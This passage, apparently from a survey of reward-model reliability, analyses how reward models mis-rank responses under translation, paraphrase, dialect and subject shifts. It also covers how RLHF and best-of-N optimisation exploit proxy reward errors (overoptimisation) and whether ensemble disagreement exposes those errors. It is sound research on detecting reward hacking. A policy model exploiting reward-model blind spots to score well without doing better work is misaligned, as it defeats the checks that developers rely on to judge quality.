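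If the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. This gives an estimated average confidence of about 87% on the original pairs and 86% with translated responses. Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but confidence by only about one, so the margins barely reflected the extra errors. With translated prompts, confidence fell more than accuracy did, to about 81%.

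Scrambling the responses had a less regular effect. At moderate rates, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident than on the original text. At extreme rates, confidence fell too, until calibration was better than on the original pairs. This better calibration isn't a useful recovery, since a model that only guesses can be perfectly calibrated.

Heavy scrambling also makes the labels less reliable. At a perturbation rate of 75%, one sentence in the study begins "titian am looking forward hearing spherule thoughts waxflower". The label on a pair of summaries records which was better before scrambling, and after scrambling this heavy there may no longer be a better one. Low accuracy on these pairs is therefore weak evidence of reward-model error, and a confidence near one half may well be correct. The results for translation and light scrambling are more informative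 because the labels probably still hold there.

### The energy score

Pikus and colleagues also tried to detect the shift. They adapted the energy score, a method from image classification, which for a pair of responses with scores $r_0$ and $r_1$ is

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\big).$$

A classifier gives an input one score per class, and training raises a class's score on inputs that resemble its examples. If all the scores are low, the energy score S is high, and the input probably resembles none of the training examples. The energy score distinguished translated pairs from original ones with an AUROC of 63.1% when the prompts were translated, 72.8% when the responses were, and 77.1% when both were. It did better than the model's confidence, which carries the same information as the margin.

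A reward score estimates a response's quality, and nothing in training makes it also measure resemblance to the training data. Two good responses with scores of 2 and 1 have an energy of −2.3. Two poor ones with scores of −2 and −3 have an energy of 1.7, even if the training set is full of poor responses like them. The margin is 1 in both cases, so the model's confidence in its ranking is the same. The zero point of the reward scores is also arbitrary, yet adding c to both scores lowers the energy score S by c.

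A scrambled summary is a worse summary, so even a perfect reward model would produce a high energy for it. The translation results are better evidence that the score responds to unfamiliarity. When both prompt and summary are in French, the summary should be about as good as it was in English, apart from translation errors, yet the energy score detected this case best.

However, unfamiliar text does not always score low. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared reward scores for matched texts in Standard American English and African American English. Eight reward models scored one dialect significantly higher, but which dialect scored higher depended on the task. Word fragments found only in the African American English texts scored higher on average than those found only in the Standard American English texts. An energy score would treat the African American English fragments as more familiar.

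Pikus and colleagues did not measure distance to the training data. Many users of a reward model see only its scores, not its embeddings, and developers often do not release their training data.

### From detecting the shift to predicting errors

The accuracies in the table limit how much any detector of this shift could say about errors. The following calculation uses the study's figures but is not part of the study. Take 1,000 original pairs and 1,000 with both prompt and responses translated. The model mis-ranks 277 of the original pairs and 356 of the translated ones. Translated pairs therefore make up 56.2% of the errors and 47.1% of the correct rankings. A perfect detector of translation, used to predict mis-ranking, has an AUROC of

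$$0.5 + \frac{0.562 - 0.471}{2} \approx 0.55.$$

That is a failure on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. The energy score detects the shift imperfectly. If it carried no information about errors within either half, its AUROC for errors would be about 0.52. Even if translation had reduced the model to guessing, a perfect detector of the shift would reach only 0.62. The study did not test whether a graded measure of distance would do better.

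### Rewording and translation in later models

The DeBERTa model is small and old, but stronger models also lose accuracy when the wording changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten of the top models on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs in which one response is agreed to be better. They applied 28 transformations to the text that should preserve its meaning, or at least the ranking of the responses.

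Accuracy did not consistently fall further when the text looked stranger. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 91% to 75% when a language model paraphrased the prompt and responses, but only to 87% when neighbouring-key typos affected 30% of the words. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more than these typos did in at least six of the ten models, even though paraphrases are ordinary English. Some of the loss may again come from the labels, because a paraphrase can blur the difference between two responses, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand.

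Their results also show that a shift in the prompt can greatly reduce accuracy. Encoding only the prompt in rot-13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, lowered the ten models' accuracy by an average of 22 points, and one of them fell from 92% to 28%. On the Reddit data, a model can often pick the better summary by its style, but RewardBench includes some requests that a good response refuses and others that it should answer, so the model has to understand the prompt.

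Rot-2, which moves each letter two places and is much rarer in web text than Rot-13, lowered accuracy by 26 points. This would be expected if error rises with unfamiliarity. But the example prompt for Rot-2 wrongly describes a shift of 13 places, which could explain part of the difference.

Even in the linear theory, distance can fail to predict errors caused by swapping answer formats. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced the Skywork model's accuracy from 95% to 73%. Both formats are familiar, and only their link with correctness has changed. If the training pairs had the same artefact, the swap would reverse the part of the embedding difference that comes from formatting. For a pair that differed only in format, u would be unchanged, because a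 difference and its negative have equal uncertainty.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) test ten similar perturbations in *Reward Auditor*, but they measure how much the reward model's confidence in the preferred response falls. A drop in predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as a degradation even though the ranking is still correct, so the results can't be read as error rates. A well-calibrated model should also be less confident when a perturbation makes the pair harder to judge.

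The effect of translation has held up across more languages and larger models. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages. Reward models with a scalar output lost more than 8% in accuracy on average, close to the loss in the Scale AI study. Language models that were only prompted to choose the better response lost about 3%.

Accuracy was generally higher in languages with more available text. URM-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. Its accuracy fell more on ordinary chat (21 points) than on reasoning (7 points), averaged over the same languages. Gureja and colleagues found that better translations raised accuracy, so part of the loss comes from damage to the text rather than its unfamiliarity.

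*CroCo* (2026) reports that newer models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, outperform the earlier baselines on this benchmark. Higher scores across languages do not by themselves show that the gap with English has closed.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), reward models trained on English preference data had higher average accuracy than models trained on data in the target language. Distance would not predict this result, because the target-language training data was much closer to the test pairs.

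Dialect causes a smaller drop than translation. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that 17 reward models were on average 4 points less accurate on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. It suggests that preference datasets contain too little of the dialect, which would fit the distance hypothesis. But by the same calculation as before, with a 4-point gap even a perfect dialect detector would predict errors with an AUROC of only 0.52 or 0.53.

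### Changes of subject

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) changed the task itself in *Generalization Analogies*, whereas translation and rewording keep it the same. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with a source dataset for training a LLaMA reward model and a target dataset for testing it. Some shifts are extreme changes of subject, difficulty or format. Others test for a particular failure, such as a preference for answers that repeat common human mistakes.

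The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, was often accurate even on tasks very different from its training data. After training on Python problems, it judged answers to questions about US history with 84% accuracy. After training on Raven's matrices, a kind of pattern puzzle, it reached 94% on a test of sycophancy but only 13% on problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which invite an intuitive wrong answer. When trained on the target tasks themselves, it reached 97% and 100%, so it was capable of both. Both targets are far from pattern puzzles, so a developer probably could not have predicted from distance alone which one the model would fail.

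Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, was more informative. Clymer and colleagues compared the trained reward model with a rule that always picks the less surprising response. The accuracies of the two correlated at 0.7 across the shifts. The reward model agreed with the rule on 70% of the target examples and with the correct answer on only 66%. It was therefore more likely to be wrong when the better response was more surprising.

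Perplexity differs from distance in two ways. It reflects the text used to pretrain the language model, which is vastly larger than the preference data. It also matters which response is surprising, because a surprising response is a danger only if it is the better of the two. Taking the average or the larger of two distances discards that information, and a developer who doesn't yet know which response is better cannot recover it. The explanation is also unsettled, because the correlation with accuracy on the target data disappeared when the low-perplexity rule performed worse than chance on the source data.

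Clymer and colleagues also tried adding target examples to the training set. For most shifts, 6 target examples out of 650 were enough to change the results completely. This is good evidence that nearest-neighbour distance predicts error, since those six examples would give the rest of the target data close neighbours. The exception was a shift from source data where the preferred response was always the shorter one to target data where it was always the longer one. The model kept preferring short responses even when 10% of its training examples came from the target.

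Accuracy under that same shift depended heavily on the training method. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than the low-perplexity rule. Mass Mean Shift leaves the network unchanged and classifies responses using the average difference between its activations on good and bad examples. It improved on the rule by 63% of the accuracy the model was capable of. Both methods used the same training and test texts, so any distance computed from the text alone would be the same for both.

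In the rewording experiments, Wu and colleagues similarly compared two reward models trained on the same responses and paraphrases. One treated the paraphrases as extra examples, while the other was penalized for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. On ordinary chat, the transformations lowered the first model's accuracy by 12.2 points and the second's by 7.9, compared with 15.3 for a model trained without paraphrases. The penalty also helped with transformations that had not appeared in training, though it reduced accuracy on the original chat pairs from 93.6% to 90.5%.

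More recent models also transfer unevenly between preference datasets. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained Llama and Qwen reward models on one dataset and tested them on others of the same broad type, such as helpfulness. The labels came from a smaller teacher model, so the results may not carry over to models trained directly on human labels. A Qwen model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset beat its teacher by 0.3 points on held-out pairs from that dataset and by 4.7 points on UltraFeedback, but trailed it by 2.6 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data. This happened even though Le and colleagues had tried to improve transfer by adding a training penalty that kept the model's internal representations close to those of the pretrained network. Differences in annotation rules and preferences between these datasets may explain part of the unevenness.

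## Reward error as a policy drifts from the training data

Experimenters chose the shift in the experiments with translation, rewording and changes of subject, but in RLHF the shift results from optimising the policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how response quality changes during that optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

### A gold reward in place of human judges

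Collecting enough human judgements to measure quality across many training runs would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, and the higher-scoring response was always labelled as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised against a proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold score to have a standard deviation of 1.

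The proxy score kept rising as optimisation continued, while the gold score rose and then fell. Label noise can't explain the gap between the two scores, because the gold model's labels have no noise. The set-up also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured drift as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the KL divergence from the initial policy to the optimised one. They took the square root because, for small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so $d$ behaves more like a length. For example, moving a normal distribution with variance 1 by a distance m gives a KL of m²/2.

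For best-of-N, the KL depends only on N. Let F be the fraction of the policy's responses to a prompt that score below a given response. Selection makes that response $N F^{N-1}$ times as likely as before, assuming no ties. The average of log F over selected responses is −1/N, so averaging the logarithm of the ratio gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The gold reward R followed a different curve for each method:

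$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d).$$

The α coefficients set the initial gain, and the β coefficients set how quickly it declines. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite, but alternatives without this problem either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

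The paper plots its fitted coefficients without listing their values. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, the best-of-N curve gives:

| N | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 candidates gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so its fit at large N was a prediction.

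The erosion also depends on the reward model. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the same drift did less harm. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and best-of-N selection from up to 8,192 responses. As the training set grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. A drift that is harmful with one reward model can be safe with another, so a KL value alone doesn't give an error rate.

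The shape of the curve doesn't show what causes the decline either. Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) still found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

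### How much of the shortfall comes from distance

Some loss occurs without any unfamiliar text. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. When optimisation raises the proxy score by one unit, the expected gold score rises by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score. Further optimisation still never lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to out-of-distribution failures, such as a proxy that has learned to favour longer answers and keeps favouring them after extra length stops improving them. They did not test this explanation separately, and noise with a different distribution could also make the gold score fall.

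A lack of data shouldn't by itself make the gold score fall. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the ideal proxy gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons. If the comparisons are uninformative about a response, it gets the average score, so further optimisation stops helping but does no harm. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must score some responses higher than the evidence warrants.

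Responses that the proxy overrates can be too rare to affect its average ranking accuracy much. Suppose one in every thousand of the initial policy's responses is terrible but gets the highest proxy score, and the proxy ranks all the others correctly. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain a terrible response, so the proxy's accuracy is at least 99.8%. Best-of-10 picks a terrible response 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. The gold reward of selected responses can therefore collapse despite the proxy's high accuracy on pairs from the initial policy.

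Best-of-N also draws every candidate from the initial policy, which in this set-up generated the proxy's training responses too. Selection only changes how often rare responses reach the user.

### KL compares whole distributions

In best-of-N selection, a perfect reward model and a useless one produce the same KL at a given N, provided that neither gives tied scores, so the KL doesn't measure how good the selection is.

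Gao and colleagues also advise against using KL to compare optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N both to reach its peak and to overoptimise. They point out that a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with reward. For example, a policy might learn to open every response with a harmless greeting that the initial policy used once in a million responses. That alone adds 13.8 to the KL, more than selecting from 60,000 candidates does, but it need not change any ranking. In contrast, increasing the share of a kind of response that the reward model badly over-scores from 1% to 10% can add as little as 0.14.

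Within reinforcement learning, KL predicted the gold reward better. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty on drift, the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on training settings.

KL also has just one value for a whole policy, so it cannot show which response is mis-scored. The corresponding quantity for a single response is the density ratio, whose logarithm KL averages. Under best-of-N this ratio is $N F^{N-1}$, which increases with the response's proxy score. The ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the proxy score and β is now the strength of the penalty, so the ratio again increases with the proxy score. In both cases, the density ratio ranks responses to one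 prompt in the same order as the reward model, so the response with the higher proxy score has the higher ratio even when that response is worse. A policy trained in practice will not match this ideal exactly, and distance in an embedding space could still add information.

The gold score for a single prompt can change irregularly as the number of candidates grows. For one riddle from the paper, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from ten candidates, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 candidates, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole answer higher than the correct answer, a sponge.

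### Reweighting the comparisons

If drift causes the reward model's errors, one should be able to reduce them by training the reward model as though its data had come from the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues tried this in their 2025 work on off-policy corrected reward modelling. They multiply each pair's loss by a weight ω:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\omega \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \omega = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^{SFT}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

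Here π is the current policy and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the supervised model that wrote the responses. The probabilities of the prompt and the label cancel, assuming neither has changed. The ratio requires no separate estimator, because a language model assigns a probability to every word. The researchers run both models over the stored responses and multiply the word probabilities. This requires access to the model that wrote the data, which developers using someone else's preference dataset may not have.

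In principle, the weights make the reward model converge to the best one for the current policy as the data grow. This improves on ordinary training only if no parameter setting gives the right reward everywhere. A setting that did would be best under every policy, and ordinary training would also find it given enough data.

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so the method works in rounds. In each round, the policy trains on 100,000 samples, then the researchers recompute the weights and retrain the reward model on the same labels. After each retraining, they also change the KL penalty to measure drift from the policy at the start of the new round instead of from the supervised model.

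The experiments covered Reddit summarisation and a shortened version of the AlpacaFarm chatbot data. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 was the gold model and labelled 278,496 pairs for each task. The main baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning, using PPO for most models and GRPO, a related algorithm, for the largest. The other baselines were DPO, WPO (a weighted form of DPO), and RLP-SPG, which retrains the reward model on the policy's own outputs with synthetic labels. The table gives the percentage of outputs that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference response.

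| Task and policy | Ordinary RL | Best other baseline | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 57.1 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 77.1 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 64.8 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 71.5 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 67.6 | 69.5 |

The corrected method did best in every case, by a wide margin on summaries and a narrow one on chat. Only the first row averages several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries was 70.4% with the corrected method, compared with 57.0% with PPO.

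### Whether the weights produced the gain

The weights in these experiments were almost equal, so the weighted training loss differed little from an ordinary one. Raw ratios vary too much to use, so Ackermann and colleagues first replaced the denominator with a mixture of 90% supervised model and 10% current policy, which caps the ratio at 10, and then raised the result to the power 0.001. After both steps, the largest possible weight is about 1.002, and a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still has a weight of 0.90.

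Separate runs with the 1-billion-parameter model on summaries point to other causes. PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and the full method won 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Changing only the KL penalty, without retraining the reward model, gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the full method's three-round gain over PPO. The full method beat this by 1.1 points after two rounds and 4.2 after three. Each figure comes from a single run, and in the main experiment the win rates of PPO and the corrected method had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points across runs.

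Ackermann and colleagues did not run a control in which they retrained the reward model with all the weights set to 1. This control matters because a retrained reward model may make different mistakes from the old one, and a policy that has learned to exploit the old mistakes would then lose its advantage. Ensembles are meant to use the same kind of difference between models.

Stronger weights didn't clearly help either. Without the mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, all well above PPO's 64.4% but with no trend. Retraining the reward model more often, which should keep it closer to the current policy, made the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because each retraining also resets the network that PPO uses to predict rewards, and its predictions are poor at first. The language-model results therefore show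 that the whole procedure improves the policy, but they are weak evidence that correcting for drift is the reason.

### Long texts and missing responses

Exact weights would be unusable on responses of ordinary length. In the earlier example, the supervised model chooses each word from two equally likely options, and the policy picks one of them 61% of the time. For one 100-word response, the average squared density ratio, which is the square of the coverage coefficient in the bound of Tang and colleagues, is about 113. A pair's weight is the product of two such ratios, so the average squared weight is about 13,000. A common rule of thumb divides the number of examples by the average squared weight, so 278,496 pairs would be equivalent to about 22 equally weighted ones. Flattening the weights avoids this loss of data but removes most of the correction.

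Reweighting also cannot supply responses that the dataset lacks. The supervised model gives every text some probability, but a finite sample can miss whole kinds of response. If the supervised model writes some kind of response once in a million times, there is a 57% chance that the 556,992 responses in these pairs include no examples of it. The policy may later write that kind of response half the time, and no choice of weights will give the reward model any examples from which to learn its quality.

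Reweighting can also fail when the training data extend towards the new responses. In the earlier example where the true reward peaks at z = 2 and the training responses stop at z = 1, the weights would favour pairs near z = 1. The reward is still rising there, so a linear reward model would keep its positive slope and still make errors beyond the peak.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) applies the same kind of weighting to DPO and similar methods. These methods don't train a separate reward model, so a better policy would not be direct evidence that a reward model had become more accurate.

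### Ranking accuracy in a toy problem

The most direct evidence that drift lowers ranking accuracy comes from a toy problem by Ackermann and colleagues. Each response is a point in a plane, the true reward is a surface with many peaks, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, too small to fit that surface everywhere. As the policy moved, the researchers drew pairs of points from it and checked how often the reward model ranked them correctly. Accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first, then began to decline. The researchers also retrained the reward model using the raw density ratios as weights, which was possible because the problem has only two dimensions. Retraining made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal.

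For the language models, Ackermann and colleagues report the quality of the final policy but not how accurately the reward model ranks its responses. For the toy problem, they report ranking accuracy only as an average over all pairs from the current policy. They do not check whether the mis-ranked pairs had the highest density ratios.

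## Whether ensembles of reward models disagree where they are wrong

Distance is worth using to find ranking errors only if it does better than the alternatives, mainly ensemble disagreement. In the linear theory, distance and disagreement are the same quantity when the ensemble members are trained in the right way. But the members of real ensembles usually start from the same pretrained language model, so they may all make the same mistake, which disagreement would not reveal.

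### Correlation between disagreement and error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles on the Reddit summarisation comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. Every member began as a copy of the same language model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher. They replaced each copy's last layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a score, then fine-tuned the whole network. For each member, they also randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2, so each member trained on about half of the comparisons.

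Their first test was active learning, in which the current model's uncertainty determines which comparisons people label next. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 unlabelled comparisons and selected one for labelling, up to a total of 4,096 labels. One version chose the comparison with the smallest margin, and another chose the one with the largest variance in the members' predicted probabilities. A third picked a member at random and chose the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. None produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing comparisons at random.

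Gleave and Irving suspect that the small-margin version failed because it favours near-ties, where labels are noisiest. Variance between members should avoid this problem, since it is meant to measure missing knowledge, but it did no better. The variance may have been a poor estimate of uncertainty, or the comparisons may all have been about equally informative, in which case no method of choosing among them would have helped.

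To separate these explanations, they trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn at random from those probabilities. Because they knew the true probability for every pair, they would not mistake label noise for the ensemble's error. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the truth, then compared it with the variance between members' predictions.

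The rank correlation between ensemble variance and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. If variance and error are jointly normal after rescaling, then of two randomly chosen pairs, the one with higher variance has the larger error about 58% of the time with three members and 62% with 42. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

This test measures error as the divergence between the predicted and true probabilities, not as mis-ranking. If the ensemble predicts 0.45 when the true probability is 0.55, it ranks the pair wrongly but the divergence is small. The divergence is roughly ten times as large or more for a prediction of 0.70 when the true probability is 0.95, even though the ranking is right. The correlation therefore shows that disagreement has some information about how far off a prediction is, but not how well it would identify mis-ranked pairs.

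Larger ensembles did better, and Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of members might be enough. That seems optimistic. Sampling error makes the measured standard deviation wrong by about half with three members but by only about 11% with 42, so most of the weakness that remained at 42 members probably had some other cause.

Gleave and Irving suggest that the shared pretrained model is the cause. Fine-tuning works with little data because each network stays close to its starting point, which also keeps the ensemble members close to one another. Earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games trained its networks from scratch, and active learning with ensembles helped in about three-quarters of the tasks. But Gleave and Irving did not test an ensemble with different pretrained models for comparison, and they tested only summarisation.

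### Twenty-five models from five pretraining runs

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran that comparison at Google in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

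The tasks were Reddit summarisation, helpful dialogue on Anthropic's preference data, and judging whether a summary is consistent with its source. For the last task, the models trained on labels for individual texts instead of preference pairs. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across the models, in per cent.

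| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

The differences appeared when the models chose among a policy's outputs. The largest reward models gave a single sampled summary an average score of 0.67. When one of them chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run scored that choice at 2.63 on average, and models from different pretraining runs scored it at 2.35. Models from the same run therefore reproduced 89% of the apparent gain over a single summary, while models from different runs reproduced only 76%.

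Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post at intervals during reinforcement learning and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as the policy changed, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between reward models from different pretraining runs. Disagreement therefore responds to the shift that optimisation causes, but whether it is greater where the reward models are wrong is a separate question.

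### How many errors a second model exposes

The same experiments allow a rough estimate of how often reward models disagree where they are wrong. When two models rank a pair differently, exactly one of them is wrong, but when they agree, both may be wrong. Given two sampled summaries, the largest models preferred the same one 78.1% of the time when the models came from different pretraining runs and 85.9% of the time when they came from the same run.

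Suppose these rates also hold on the labelled validation pairs, where each model contradicts 28.6% of the labels. Two models from different runs would then disagree on 21.9% of pairs, and by symmetry each would be wrong in half of those cases, or about 11% of all pairs. Both models would be wrong on another 17.7% of pairs, so comparing one model with a second would reveal only 38% of the first model's errors.

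Some of the recorded errors are due to wrong labels. The table includes a second estimate that corrects for this, using the earlier figure of 16% wrong labels. It also gives the AUROC for predicting the first model's errors from whether the second model disagrees with it.

| | Different pretraining runs | Same pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Errors exposed, by recorded labels | 38% | 25% |
| AUROC, by recorded labels | 0.61 | 0.57 |
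| Errors exposed, corrected for wrong labels | 59% | 38% |
| AUROC, corrected for wrong labels | 0.73 | 0.65 |

These figures could be off in either direction. Two summaries from one policy are probably closer in quality than the labelled pairs, which came from various sources, so the reward models may disagree less on the labelled pairs than the estimate assumes. But the spread of scores across five members contains more information than one yes-or-no disagreement. The advantage of separate pretraining is large under both assumptions about labels, which supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, though a large share of the errors still goes undetected.

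### Shared and member-specific error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe this limit mathematically. Put the members' scores on a common scale, and write the error of member j on a response as a part c that every member shares plus a part $u_j$ of its own. If all the parts are independent, average zero over the candidate responses and the $u_j$ have equal variance, then for J members

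$$e_j = c + u_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where $\bar e$ is the error of the mean score and D is the variance of the members' scores for the response. The shared part appears in the ensemble's error but not in the disagreement. If both parts have a variance of 1, five members give an error variance of 1.2 and an expected disagreement of 0.8. With a thousand members, the error variance is still just above 1.

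What the shared part does to a choice of response depends on how the developer combines the members' scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{weighted}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i(R_i).$$

The mean score doesn't reflect disagreement among the ensemble's members. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score, so a response scores well only if every member rates it highly. The uncertainty-weighted rule takes the mean of the scores and subtracts λ times their variance.

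Suppose a three-member ensemble scores three invented responses to a prompt, and λ is 0.5.

| Response | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.0 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Off-topic answer | 0.0 | 6.0, 0.3, 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.3 | −1.4 |
| Padded list | 1.0 | 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Between the plain answer and the off-topic one, the mean selects the off-topic one because one member scores it far too high. The other two rules select the plain answer. When the padded list is added, all three rules select the list. Every member scores it about 2 too high, but its scores vary exactly as much as the plain answer's.

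No calculation on these scores could detect that mistake. If the padded list were truly worth 3.0, the members' scores would be the same, and they would be correct. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that any quantity that averages zero over the candidate responses can be added to the true quality and subtracted from every member's error without changing any score. Detecting shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as a human judgement, or a further assumption about where such errors occur.

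Disagreement can still predict error if shared errors and member-specific errors tend to be large on the same responses. When errors are normally distributed and equally large on all responses, the variance between members is statistically independent of the error in their mean, so it cannot predict that error. But if unfamiliar responses have larger errors of both kinds, disagreement will be higher where shared errors are larger, even though it does not measure them. The correlations of 0.25 to 0.36 suggest that this happens to a limited extent.

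Adding members also brings diminishing returns when the ensemble's mean score is used to choose among candidates. Afrin and Shihab assume that each member's errors average zero and that errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. They show that the highest-scoring of K candidates is then overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error. If the shared and member-specific variances are equal, going from one member to five lowers this limit by 23%, and an infinite ensemble would lower it by 29%.

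In one comparison, averaging four real reward models reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. This probably understates their independence, because error was measured against another learned model. Random noise in that model makes it deviate from all four at once, which looks the same as an error the four share.

### Whether penalising disagreement improves the choice

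Coste and colleagues report the most favourable results for ensembles. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and smaller reward models as proxies for it, but in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. Each ensemble had five members that started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. The members differed only in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data.

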